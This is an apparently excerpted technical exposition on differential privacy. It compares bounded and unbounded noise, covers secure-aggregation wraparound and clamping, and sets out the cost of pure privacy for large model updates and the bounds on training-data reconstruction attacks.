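Let the true sum be an integer $s$, and let $Z$ be integer noise that does not depend on the data. Let $b$ be the largest value that $Z$ can take. Suppose one person's data raise the sum from $s$ to $s + 1$. The output $s + 1 + b$ then has probability $P[Z = b]$ with that person's data and probability zero without them. The definition of differential privacy requires

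$$P[Z = b] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0 + \delta ,$$

so $\delta$ must be at least $P[Z = b]$, however large $\varepsilon$ is. If the person can raise the sum by $\Delta$, then $\delta$ must be at least the total probability of the noise values above $b - \Delta$.

For example, suppose the true count is 5 without a particular person and 6 with them, and the noise is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. An attacker who sees 7 knows that the true count is 6. This happens a third of the time when the person takes part, so $\delta$ is at least 1/3.

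Discrete Laplace noise does much better, because its extreme values are rare. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and sensitivity 1, if the distribution is cut off at ±10, the value 10 has a probability of 2.1 in 100,000. The table gives the smallest possible $\delta$ for several cut-offs.

| Noise limited to | Smallest $\delta$ at $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|
| ±5 | $3.1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| ±10 | $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
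| ±20 | $9.5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| ±30 | $4.3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| ±88 | $2.8 \times 10^{-39}$ |

These values are exact. Geng, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Utility Tradeoff in Approximate Differential Privacy*, show that independent noise satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if and only if

$$P[Z \in S] - e^{\varepsilon} \, P[Z \in S + d] \;\le\; \delta$$

for every set $S$ and every shift $d$ of at most $\Delta$. For discrete Laplace noise, only the value at the cut-off breaks the $e^{\varepsilon}$ limit, so its probability is the whole of $\delta$.

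The noise cut-off has to be further out when one client can shift many coordinates. If a client shifts each of a million coordinates by one grid step and the noise stops at ±10, an average of about 21 coordinates will have values that would be impossible without that client. With a cut-off at ±30, the chance of even one such coordinate is about 4 in 100 million.

Finite-precision arithmetic can cause the same problem without any deliberate cut-off. Zarei and Vinterbo explain in *Secure Multiparty Computation of the Laplace Mechanism* that rounding can make an output possible for one dataset and impossible for its neighbour.

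When each client adds a bounded share of the noise, the total reaches its limit only if every client draws the extreme value. If 100 clients each add −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the total reaches 100 with probability about $2 \times 10^{-48}$. The proof still rules out $\delta = 0$, but nobody will ever observe this event. Bounded noise can therefore have a negligible $\delta$. The difference from zero matters only if a designer requires pure differential privacy.

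### Choosing the cut-off

Geng and colleagues start from the $\delta$ they are willing to accept and work out where to cut the noise off. Their noise has a Laplace density, which falls as fast as $\varepsilon$ permits, and stops at

$$A = \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon} \ln\left(1 + \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{2\delta}\right) .$$

The noise then falls between $A - \Delta$ and $A$ with probability exactly $\delta$. For $\Delta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the bound $A$ is about 11.4.

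The cut-off barely reduces the noise in this case, from an average size of 1 for ordinary Laplace noise to 0.9999. The reduction is large only when $\delta$ is about as large as $\varepsilon$. If the two are equal and very small, the average size is 19% of that of Laplace noise. Geng and colleagues prove that no other independent noise does noticeably better in these extremes.

For a single number, truncated Laplace noise was also smaller than the best Gaussian noise in all the paper's comparisons. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 3.73, which gives an average absolute value of about 3.

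A limit on the noise can do more than prevent wraparound. *On the Differential Privacy and Interactivity of Privacy Sandbox Reports* (Ghazi, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) analyses a proposed feature of Google's system for measuring advertisements. The service would add discrete Laplace noise, limited to ±$\tau$, to each category's total and publish only noisy totals above $\tau$. A category with no data could then never appear in the results. Because $\tau$ grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$, a smaller $\delta$ requires a higher threshold and hides more small categories.

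### Wraparound as the price of pure privacy

Secure aggregation shows the server only $s + Z$ modulo $m$. Let $R$ be the set of remainders modulo $m$ that the noise can take. If $\delta = 0$ and one person can change the sum by 1, every output possible for $s$ must also be possible for $s + 1$. Shifting $R$ by one must therefore give $R$ again. Repeatedly shifting any remainder in $R$ by one reaches all $m$ remainders, so $R$ must contain them all.

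The designer therefore cannot rule out wraparound. If the noise covers all $m$ remainders, its largest and smallest values are at least $m - 1$ apart. If the true sum can be either $s$ or $s + 1$, the largest and smallest noisy sums are at least $m$ apart, so the modulus cannot represent both correctly. Any modulus large enough to exclude wraparound makes $\delta$ positive.

A designer can instead accept wraparound. Ghazi, Pagh and Velingker (2019), in *Scalable and Differentially Private Distributed Aggregation in the Shuffled Model*, use discrete Laplace noise that takes each remainder exactly once. For an odd modulus $N$ and a parameter $p$ between 0 and 1, the noise has the probabilities

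$$P[Z = k] = \frac{(1-p)\, p^{|k|}}{1 + p - 2p^{(N+1)/2}}, \qquad k = -\tfrac{N-1}{2}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{2} .$$

The possible values modulo $N$ form a circle, and $|k|$ is the distance from $k$ to zero along it. A shift of $t$ steps changes this distance by at most $t$, even if it wraps around between the largest and smallest values, so each probability changes by at most a factor of $p^{-t}$. Setting $p = e^{-\varepsilon/\Delta}$ gives pure $\varepsilon$-differential privacy.

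With $N = 21$ and $p = e^{-1}$, this is the earlier noise bounded at ±10. If the true sum is 1 and the noise is 10, the total is 11, which wraps around to −10. The output −10 has the same probability, 2.1 in 100,000, when the true sum is 0. The output 11, which exposed the person, can no longer occur, but the server now receives −10 in its place.

Such errors become frequent if true sums are near the edge of the range. If the true sum is 8, noise of 3 or more causes wraparound, which happens 3.6% of the time. With $N = 81$ and true sums between −10 and 10, the probability of wraparound is at most about $2.5 \times 10^{-14}$. A larger modulus makes accuracy failures rare while keeping $\delta = 0$.

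Ghazi and colleagues also reduce the damage when a noisy total leaves the expected range. They choose a modulus more than three times the largest true sum. The server lowers results slightly above that maximum to the maximum, and treats results just below the modulus, which come from slightly negative totals, as zero. Their complete protocol still has a positive $\delta$ because it hides individual contributions by shuffling random pieces of them, which has a small chance of failing.

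With secure aggregation, clients can get the same kind of guarantee from ordinary Pólya shares. The shares add up to unbounded discrete Laplace noise, which gives $\delta = 0$, and reducing the noisy sum modulo $m$ is post-processing, so it preserves the guarantee. *Accurate, private, secure, federated U-statistics with higher degree* relies on this kind of noise for pure differential privacy, so its bound on the size of the noise matters only for accuracy.

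### Limiting the output

The impossibility proof depends on outputs at the edge of the noise range. If the parties prevent these outputs, bounded noise can achieve $\delta = 0$.

Bounded noise can give pure differential privacy ($\delta = 0$) with clamping, which replaces any result outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. Suppose the true sum lies between 0 and 20. The parties jointly draw discrete Laplace noise with scale 1, limited to ±30, add it to the sum, and turn results below 0 into 0 and results above 20 into 20. Every result from 0 to 20 is then possible for every true sum. The mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1.00001$, where the excess over 1 comes from the cut-off at ±30. With noise limited to ±20, $\varepsilon$ would be 1.31. With noise limited to ±19, a true sum of 0 could never produce 20, so $\delta$ would be positive.

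Clamping biases results near the ends of the range. If the true sum is 0, the result in the example averages 0.43, because clamping removes negative noise but keeps positive noise. The bias is negligible for sums far from both ends.

The parties must clamp the noisy sum before anyone sees it, because a server that clamps it after receiving it already has the revealing value. Ordinary secure aggregation only adds, so it cannot clamp. Clamping therefore requires a secure computation that can compare secret numbers for every coordinate.

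Another way to limit the output is to redraw the noise until the result falls within the range. Holohan, Braghin and colleagues (2018), in *The Bounded Laplace Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, show that this usually weakens the guarantee if the noise scale stays the same. If $q$ is the true value, $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the range and the Laplace noise has scale $\lambda$, a single draw falls within the range with probability

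$$C_q = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(e^{-(q-l)/\lambda} + e^{-(u-q)/\lambda}\right) .$$

Redrawing divides every probability inside the range by $C_q$, which depends on the data and so contributes to the ratio that differential privacy limits.

For a range from 0 to 10 and a scale of 1, $C_q$ is 0.50 at $q = 0$ and 0.82 at $q = 1$. A mechanism designed for $\varepsilon = 1$ and sensitivity 1 then has an actual $\varepsilon$ of 1.49. Restoring $\varepsilon = 1$ requires a scale of about 1.61, or 61% more noise before redrawing. Holohan and colleagues give a numerical method for finding the right scale. They also mention a published classifier that redrew its noise to avoid negative standard deviations but did not make this correction, so it did not provide the claimed privacy.

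Redrawing makes the distribution of the noise depend on the sum, so clients cannot each draw a share of it. The parties could draw the noise in a joint computation, but they would have to draw a fixed number of candidates every time, as they do for discrete Gaussian noise.

The names of these mechanisms are misleading. Holohan and colleagues use "truncation" for clamping the output and "bounding" for redrawing it, while Geng and colleagues use "truncated" for noise with a cut-off. Cutting off the noise alone makes $\delta$ positive, whereas clamping or redrawing the output can give $\delta = 0$. A reader checking a claim of "bounded Laplace noise with $\delta = 0$" has to find out whether the limit applies to the noise or to the output.

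### The discrete Gaussian has a positive delta

The discrete Gaussian does not give differential privacy with $\delta = 0$, because the ratio between an output's probabilities under neighbouring datasets grows without limit in the tails. This is true even though an exact sampler never fails and the usual guarantee, concentrated differential privacy, has a single parameter $\rho$ and no $\delta$.

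Adding the noise in shares does not change this. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), a system for answering many statistical queries without a trusted party, uses sums of discrete Gaussian values and also proves concentrated differential privacy.

Reducing the noisy sum modulo $m$ formally brings $\delta$ to zero, because only $m$ outputs remain and all have positive probability. For discrete Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$, a shift of one step changes no probability by more than a factor of $e^{m/2\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 50$ and $m = 4{,}096$, this gives a pure $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.82 for one coordinate. If a client can shift a million coordinates by one step each, however, the bound grows to about 820,000, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee.

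### Noise from coin flips

Binomial noise is the number of heads in a fixed number of fair coin flips, minus the expected number. It is bounded, and each client can generate a share of it. Adding it to a sum gives differential privacy only with $\delta$ above zero, but $\delta$ can be tiny. With 1,000 flips, a sensitivity of 1 and $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta$ is below $10^{-48}$.

A practical drawback of binomial noise is that it has no Rényi guarantee, as Chen and colleagues point out about cpSGD, a federated learning system that uses it. Rényi differential privacy limits the average of a power of the ratio between an output's probabilities under two datasets. A single output that is possible with one dataset and impossible with the other makes this average infinite. Any bounded noise that a mechanism simply adds to an integer sum has the same problem. The designer then has to track the privacy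 loss over many rounds with less precise methods, which Capano and colleagues warn can lead to more noise than necessary.

In the Poisson binomial mechanism, each client's value sets the probability that its coins land on heads. Chen and colleagues keep this probability between 1/4 and 3/4, so when $n$ clients flip $b$ coins each, every total number of heads from 0 to $nb$ is possible, whatever the clients' data. The impossibility proof does not apply, because the mechanism does not add independent noise.

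The mechanism therefore satisfies pure differential privacy without any wraparound, but with a large $\varepsilon$. Suppose one client's value changes from the lowest possible to the highest. With $\theta = 1/4$, the probability of heads rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and the total $nb$, which requires every coin of every client to land on heads, becomes $3^b$ times as likely. In general, for one coordinate,

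$$\varepsilon = b \ln \frac{1 + 2\theta}{1 - 2\theta} .$$

This is about 1.1 for one coin and 17.6 for 16 coins, whether there are ten clients or ten thousand, because other clients' coins do not help in the extreme case where they all land on heads. Over a million coordinates, the pure $\varepsilon$ can reach the hundreds of thousands.

Chen and colleagues' Rényi guarantee is much more useful because it becomes stronger as $n$ grows. With 1,000 clients and one coin each, a normal approximation gives $\varepsilon$ below 0.2 for one coordinate at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The formula for pure privacy also assumes that the client stays and only its value changes. If the definition instead allows the client to be removed, the largest possible total falls by $b$, and $\delta$ becomes positive again.

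### Noise with a guaranteed error bound

Dagan and Kur (2022), in *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy*, study the release of $k$ numbers, each of which one person can change by at most $\Delta$. With Gaussian noise, the largest of the $k$ errors tends to grow with $k$ even if the standard deviation stays the same. Dagan and Kur instead design noise whose size never exceeds a constant times

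$$\frac{\Delta \sqrt{k \ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} .$$

This is of the same order as the standard deviation of Gaussian noise that gives the same guarantee. The zero failure probability applies only to the error bound, and the privacy guarantee still has a positive $\delta$.

The probability density of the noise falls smoothly to zero at its limit. One such distribution has a density proportional to $\exp(-1/(1-\eta^2)^2)$, where $\eta$ is the noise divided by its limit. At 90% of the limit, the density is about 400 billion times lower than at the centre. An attacker can still get a decisive answer when the noise lands very close to the limit, but this is far less likely than with a distribution that stops abruptly.

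Dagan and Kur calculated the noise needed for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$. For a million numbers, the 95th percentile of the largest error was 29% lower with their noise than with Gaussian noise. The absolute limit on their noise was 28% lower than the 99.9th percentile of the largest Gaussian error. For a thousand numbers, the 95th percentiles were about equal.

Dagan and Kur's mechanism adds real-valued noise to exact answers held by one trusted party, so secure aggregation would need a discrete version. This would help most if the noise were drawn jointly, because the bounds on separate shares add up. Dagan and Kur also prove that, if the noise density has a single peak, independent bounded noise is not optimal when $\delta$ is extremely small.

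### What the cryptography adds to delta

A system that uses encryption usually has a positive $\delta$, even if its noise has $\delta = 0$. Standard cryptography protects only against attackers with limited computing power, and it allows them a tiny probability of success. Computational differential privacy includes this probability in $\delta$. Capano and colleagues conclude that cryptographic systems therefore cannot achieve $\delta = 0$, but typical values such as $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, make no practical difference. Some designs also add to $\delta$ the probability that a joint sampler fails or overflows.

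Cheu and Yan (2021), in *Pure Differential Privacy from Secure Intermediaries*, examine what a protocol needs to keep $\delta$ at zero. Cryptographers often measure security by statistical distance, the largest difference between an event's probability in the real protocol and its probability in an ideal one. A protocol that reveals everything with probability $2^{-128}$ is almost perfect by this measure, but it cannot give pure differential privacy because the ratio between an event's two probabilities can be infinite.

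Cheu and Yan instead require that this ratio stay within a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ for every event. Their aggregation protocol meets this condition using a shuffler, a service that puts the clients' messages in random order, but it has a small probability of computing the wrong sum. Combined with discrete Laplace noise, the protocol gives pure differential privacy with an error of order $1/\varepsilon$, as in the central model, even if half the clients are corrupt. The proof assumes a perfect shuffler, and one that relies on ordinary encryption would reintroduce a small $\delta$.

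### The price of pure privacy for a million coordinates

Laplace noise, which gives pure privacy, is smaller than Gaussian noise for a single number at common settings. For a model update it is larger, because it must scale with the sum of the update's absolute coordinates, and clipping limits the update's Euclidean length, not that sum.

If a client's update has length at most $c$ and $d$ coordinates, the absolute values can add up to $c\sqrt{d}$. This happens when the length is spread evenly, which is roughly what the random rotation before rounding achieves. The standard deviations per coordinate are then

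$$\sigma_{\text{Laplace}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\, c \sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{Gauss}} = \frac{c \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon} .$$

The Gaussian formula is the standard one that Capano and colleagues use. The table shows the results for $c = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

| Coordinates | Laplace noise, $\delta = 0$ | Gaussian noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
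| 1 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 14 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 4.8 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 4.8 | 290 |

With a million coordinates, pure privacy requires about 290 times as much noise as the standard formula gives for Gaussian noise. That formula slightly overstates the Gaussian noise needed, and with the exact value of 3.73 the ratio would be about 380.

If 10,000 clients all send the same update of length 1, the sum has length 10,000. The Gaussian noise vector has a length of about 4,800, so the server can still see the direction of the sum. The Laplace noise vector has a length of about 1.4 million, which hides it. Matching the signal-to-noise ratio of the Gaussian case would require almost three million clients in the round.

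A better mechanism could not close most of this gap. Dagan and Kur note that the lowest possible error for $k$ numbers is of order $k\Delta/\varepsilon$ under pure privacy and $\Delta\sqrt{k \ln(1/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ when $\delta$ is positive and not extremely small. For a million numbers and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the first is about 295 times the second, ignoring constant factors. The limit also applies to clipped updates, because an update may change every coordinate by $c/\sqrt{d}$ without exceeding length $c$.

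The gap between Laplace and Gaussian noise widens over repeated rounds. If a client takes part in 1,500 rounds and the designer wants $\varepsilon = 1$ in total, Laplace noise with $\delta = 0$ must be 1,500 times as large in each round as it would be for a single round, but Gaussian noise only about 39 times as large. The ratio of Laplace to Gaussian noise then grows from 290 to about 11,000.

Most of the extra noise comes from requiring $\delta$ to be exactly zero. Reducing $\delta$ from $10^{-5}$ to $2^{-128}$, a failure probability typically allowed for the cryptography, increases the Gaussian noise by a factor of only 2.8. Switching to Laplace noise to reach $\delta = 0$ increases the noise by a further factor of about 106.

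Noise can protect well even if its pure $\varepsilon$ is very large. Reducing the Laplace noise to the Gaussian's standard deviation of 4.8 raises its pure $\varepsilon$ to about 290, which by itself guarantees nothing. For an evenly spread update, however, a normal approximation gives the same noise $\varepsilon \approx 1.1$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The pure $\varepsilon$ is much larger because it covers even the outcome in which the noise in all million coordinates happens to favour the same conclusion, whereas the smaller $\varepsilon$ leaves out a very unlikely set of outcomes.

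## How far noise of a given size limits reconstruction

A differential privacy guarantee limits every attack on the noisy sum, including attacks not yet invented. The limit depends on the noise and on how well the attacker could have guessed without seeing the sum.

### Measuring success against a blind guess

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who wants to recover one unknown record, the target. The attack succeeds if the guess is within a chosen error of the target. For a photograph, the error might be the average difference between corresponding pixels in the guess and the target. If the attacker only wants a four-digit number plate in the photograph, the guess must get all four digits right and the background is irrelevant.

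Some guesses succeed by luck, so a success rate needs a baseline. Balle and colleagues represent what the attacker already knows as a probability distribution over possible targets, called the prior. The baseline $\kappa$ is the probability that the best guess from the prior alone succeeds. If the target is one of 10,000 equally likely number plates, $\kappa$ is 1/10,000.

Their attacker, the "informed adversary", also knows the training algorithm and every record except the target. Few real attackers know this much, but a limit on this attacker's success also applies to anyone who knows less. Under client-level privacy, the target is all of one client's data, and the attacker knows every other client's update.

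### Deriving the bound

For a possible target $z$, let $E_z$ be the set of outputs that lead the attacker to a successful guess. Let $P_z$ be the distribution of outputs when the target is $z$, and $Q$ the distribution when the target is missing from the data. The definition of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy gives

$$P_z(E_z) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, Q(E_z) + \delta .$$

Averaged over the prior, the left side is the attacker's probability of success. The average of $Q(E_z)$ is the probability that a guess based on data without the target happens to be close to it. Such a guess cannot do better than the baseline, so

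$$\text{success} \;\le\; \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon} + \delta .$$

Balle and colleagues prove this for $\delta = 0$. The general form also follows from a result in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose $\delta = 0$ and the attacker's best blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the guarantee limits that chance to 2,981 times its original value, or about 0.3%. At $\varepsilon = 15$ the factor is 3.3 million, so the bound exceeds 100% and places no limit on the attacker's success.

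A sharper bound exists for pure differential privacy. If $\varepsilon$ covers replacing one record with another, no possible target makes an output more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as any other target does. Seeing the output can therefore raise the odds of a correct guess by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, write this as

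$$\text{success} \;\le\; \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 1/\kappa} .$$

| Baseline chance | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (did this person take part?) | 73% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 (a four-digit number) | 0.03% | 23% | 99.7% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 0.3% | 77% |

The same guarantee can therefore protect a long secret but not a short one. Even the sharper bound gives little assurance of protection at $\varepsilon = 15$.

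### What a delta of zero gains

Reducing $\delta$ to zero lowers the simple bound by $\delta$. With a one-in-a-million baseline, $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the bound falls from 0.299% to 0.298%. If getting $\delta = 0$ requires raising $\varepsilon$ to 9, the bound rises to 0.81%.

The additive term matters more when the baseline is extremely small. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, consider an attacker who doesn't know what a small CIFAR-10 photograph looks like and must guess every pixel value to within 32 brightness levels out of 255. The baseline is about $10^{-1850}$, so for any $\varepsilon$ below 4,000 the term $\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$ is negligible and the bound is simply $\delta$.

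Even then, $\delta$ may overstate the risk to the image. A lemma in *Lower Bounds for Private Graph Optimization Problems using Reconstruction Attacks* (2026) writes $\delta$ as a sum, over the outputs, of the amount by which each output's probability exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its probability under the neighbouring dataset. For the discrete Laplace noise cut off at ±10, all of $\delta$ comes from the one output that reveals for certain that the target raised a coordinate. This is a real loss of privacy, but it reveals far less than the image itself.

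If an attacker targets $n$ people at once, the additive term in Swanberg and colleagues' bound grows to $n\delta$. For 10,000 clients, this term is 0.1 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and about $3 \times 10^{-35}$ at $\delta = 2^{-128}$. Protecting everyone in a large round therefore requires a very small $\delta$, though it does not have to be zero.

### Tighter limits for Gaussian noise

A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describes Gaussian noise poorly. Balle and colleagues obtain a better limit from the concentrated differential privacy parameter $\rho = \Delta^2/2\sigma^2$:

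$$\text{success} \;\le\; \exp\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\kappa)} - \sqrt{\rho}\right)^2\right) \quad \text{if } \rho < \ln(1/\kappa).$$

Hayes and colleagues work with the output distributions directly. They consider all sets of outputs that have probability at most $\kappa$ without the target, and find the highest probability that any of these sets can have with the target. For a single release with Gaussian noise, the answer is

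$$\text{success} \;\le\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same kind of bound for an attacker who already knows that the target is close to a particular record. $\Delta$ then only has to cover the differences that such targets can make, so less noise is enough.

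The table applies both approaches to one round, with a baseline of one in a million. It gives the noise as the standard deviation per coordinate of the sum, in multiples of the clipping limit.

| Noise | $\varepsilon$ at $\delta = 10^{-6}$ | Limit from $\kappa e^{\varepsilon} + \delta$ | Direct limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.0004% | 0.0003% |
| 1 | 5.8 | 0.03% | 0.009% |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 27% | 0.3% |
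| 0.3 | 23 | none | 7.8% |
| 0.07 | 177 | none | almost 100% |

The last three rows correspond to the noise levels in Kairouz and colleagues' largest language-model run. At a noise level of 0.5, the ordinary guarantee looks almost worthless, but the direct calculation limits the attacker's chance of success to 0.3%. At 0.07, the level chosen to preserve accuracy, an informed attacker could pick the right candidate from a million almost every time. These figures are for continuous noise, but discrete Gaussian shares give nearly the same results if each is several grid steps wide.

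Kulynych and colleagues apply the direct approach to the state-level data of the 2020 US Census, which have $\varepsilon = 10.6$ at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. A standard analysis gives an upper bound of more than 99 percentage points on the rise in an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute. Balle and colleagues' method gives a bound of 73 points, and the direct method gives 52. Setting the noise by the direct method requires about 20% less noise for the same risk. In one text-classification test, this raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

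Hayes and colleagues also built an attack to check how close their limit is to what an attacker can achieve. They studied DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for differentially private training, which clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum at every step. Their attacker has a list of ten candidates, one of which is the target. At each step, the attacker subtracts the gradients of all known records from the noisy sum and measures how well each candidate's gradient lines up with what remains. The attacker then guesses the candidate with the highest total over all steps.

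Hayes and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits with 100 steps, adjusting the noise to keep $\varepsilon = 4$ at two different rates of participation. When almost every record took part in every step, the attack succeeded about 32% of the time, against a limit of 35%. When each record took part in only 1% of the steps, it succeeded 15% of the time, against a limit of 20%. The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore carry different risks of reconstruction.

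### Recovering a whole image

Picking the right image from a million candidates takes about 20 bits of information. Reconstructing an unfamiliar image takes far more, so noise too weak to hide the right candidate may still prevent an attacker from reconstructing the image without a list of candidates.

Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, prove that an output with parameter $\rho$ reveals at most $\rho$ nats (about $1.44\rho$ bits) of information about the target on average. At a noise level of 0.07, $\rho$ is about 102 for one round, so the limit is about 147 bits. That is more than enough to choose from the list, but only about a tenth of the 1,403 bits that Elkordy and colleagues estimate for one CIFAR-10 image.

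The effect on reconstruction error depends on the number of dimensions. If the target has $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues' bound becomes

$$\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{\text{squared error of the best blind guess}} \;\ge\; e^{-2\rho/d} .$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If those values were independent, at least 94% of the squared error would remain with $\rho = 102$. Real images have far fewer independent features, because neighbouring pixels are similar. If 100 features determined the whole image, the same noise would guarantee only that at least 13% of the error remained.

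Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also show that attacks become feasible at roughly the point where their bound no longer rules them out. They trained a linear model, added Gaussian noise to its weights and gave the attacker every record except the target. At the exact optimum, the gradients of the regularisation term and of the loss on each record sum to zero. The attacker substitutes the noisy weights into this equation and subtracts the known terms, which leaves a multiple of the target plus noise. For suitable training settings, the relative squared error is at most of order $d/\rho$. Together with their bound, this means that reconstruction is impossible when $\rho$ is far below $d$ and succeeds when $\rho$ is far above it. If the data lie in a known $s$-dimensional subspace, the transition moves to $\rho \approx s$.

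Experiments on photographs of elephants and pandas showed the same transition. The lower bound on the error applies to any model, but the proof that the attack succeeds covers only linear regression. It is therefore still an open question where the transition lies for deep networks.

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, calculate a similar guarantee for DP-SGD from real image collections. Their attacker sees every noisy update and knows all other records and the data distribution. They divide the attacker's typical error by the error of the best blind guess, so a value of 1 means the updates did not help the attacker. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the guaranteed value for pixels was between 0.68 and 0.75 on four collections. On photographs of faces at $\varepsilon = 16$, it was 0.51, while the classifier was only one percentage point less accurate than one trained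 without noise.

The true protection is probably better than these values indicate, because Bourne and Allison divide each image into blocks and assume that all the leaked information helps with every block. This assumption alone lowered the guarantee by 0.10 to 0.33. However, the guarantee is an average over the population, so an attacker may recover an individual image much more accurately.

Earlier limits on squared error were much looser. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* gives the limit from *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) as $1/(4(e^{\varepsilon} - 1))$, with pixel values from 0 to 1. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the guaranteed minimum for the typical pixel error is less than 1% of the brightness range, which would hide nothing. The 2022 limits are also strictest for attackers who use no prior knowledge, but real attackers know, for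 instance, that photographs are mostly smooth.

### Realistic attackers

The informed attacker's greatest advantage is knowing everyone else's data. Hayes and colleagues repeated their attack without subtracting the other records' gradients. Its success fell somewhat with four other records in the training set, and it did no better than chance with 128. An honest-but-curious server that sees only a sum over many clients cannot subtract the other updates either, because it does not know them.

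Reconstruction also depends on whether the attacker has a list of candidates. An attacker who knew all other records but had no list, and searched for an image by gradient matching, began to get good results only at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000 for handwritten digits and between 1,000 and 10,000 for CIFAR-10. Noise too weak to satisfy the formal bounds may therefore still stop a typical attack. But a better attack could appear later, and an attacker who controls other clients may obtain the missing knowledge.

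The bounds can overstate the protection, because Swanberg and colleagues assume that the targets' data are independent of one another. If several clients hold copies of the same photograph, the guarantee for one client does not limit what the sum reveals about the photograph.

### What a fixed limit on the noise reveals

An attacker who faces bounded noise can rule out some values with certainty. Suppose one example alone activates a neuron, so that dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives a pixel's brightness. The server sees a weight gradient of 50 and a bias gradient of 100, and the noise in each is within ±5. The true weight gradient lies between 45 and 55 and the true bias gradient between 95 and 105. The pixel's brightness must then lie between

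$$\frac{45}{105} \approx 0.43 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{55}{95} \approx 0.58 .$$

Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as uniform noise on this range, about 2.9, would give the attacker a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.56. The bound therefore makes the attacker's interval certain but hardly any narrower. If the server had instead seen gradients of 2 and 4, the true bias gradient could be anything from −1 to 9, and every brightness from 0 to 1 would remain possible because the noise is larger than the gradient.

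When clients add bounded shares, the interval certain to contain the true value is usually too wide to help. In the earlier example with 10,000 clients, it extends 300 standard deviations of the total noise in each direction.

Joint noise with a flat distribution is far more dangerous if the attacker knows the other updates. Suppose there are a million candidate updates, each changing all of a million coordinates by +1 or −1 grid step at random. The noise in each coordinate is uniform between −8,660 and 8,660 steps, so its standard deviation is 5,000 steps, five times the length of a candidate update. The attacker subtracts a candidate and everything else known from the sum, and rejects the candidate if any remaining value exceeds 8,660 steps in size.

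A wrong candidate differs from the true one by two steps in about half the coordinates. Each of these coordinates rules it out with probability 2/17,321, so on average about 58 of them do. The chance that none does is about $10^{-25}$, so the attacker almost always finds the true candidate. With Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, the attacker's chance of success is at most 2.6 in a million.

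The flat distribution causes this failure because its extreme values are as likely as any others. Bounded noise avoids the failure if its probabilities become tiny near the limit, as with discrete Laplace noise of scale 1 cut off at ±30.

### Observing the same value repeatedly

Averaging several noisy copies of a value reduces the error with any ordinary noise. With uniform noise between $-b$ and $b$, the attacker can do better by taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest observations. After $n$ releases, the standard errors are

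$$\text{average: } \frac{b}{\sqrt{3n}}, \qquad \text{midpoint: } b\sqrt{\frac{2}{(n+1)(n+2)}} .$$

With 100 releases, the average has an error of 5.8% of $b$ and the midpoint an error of 1.4%. With 10,000 releases, these errors fall to 0.58% and 0.014%. The attacker also gets an interval guaranteed to contain the true value, because that value cannot be more than $b$ from any observation. After 100 releases, this interval is about 4% of $b$ wide on average.

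The midpoint works well when some observations are almost certain to land close to each limit. Noise with thin tails rarely comes that close, so the midpoint loses its advantage. In 100 draws of the discrete Laplace noise cut off at ±30, the largest value is typically 4 or 5. The interval certain to contain the true value is therefore about 51 steps wide, while the error of the average is 0.14 steps. The attacker is better off ignoring the limit and averaging, as with unbounded noise.

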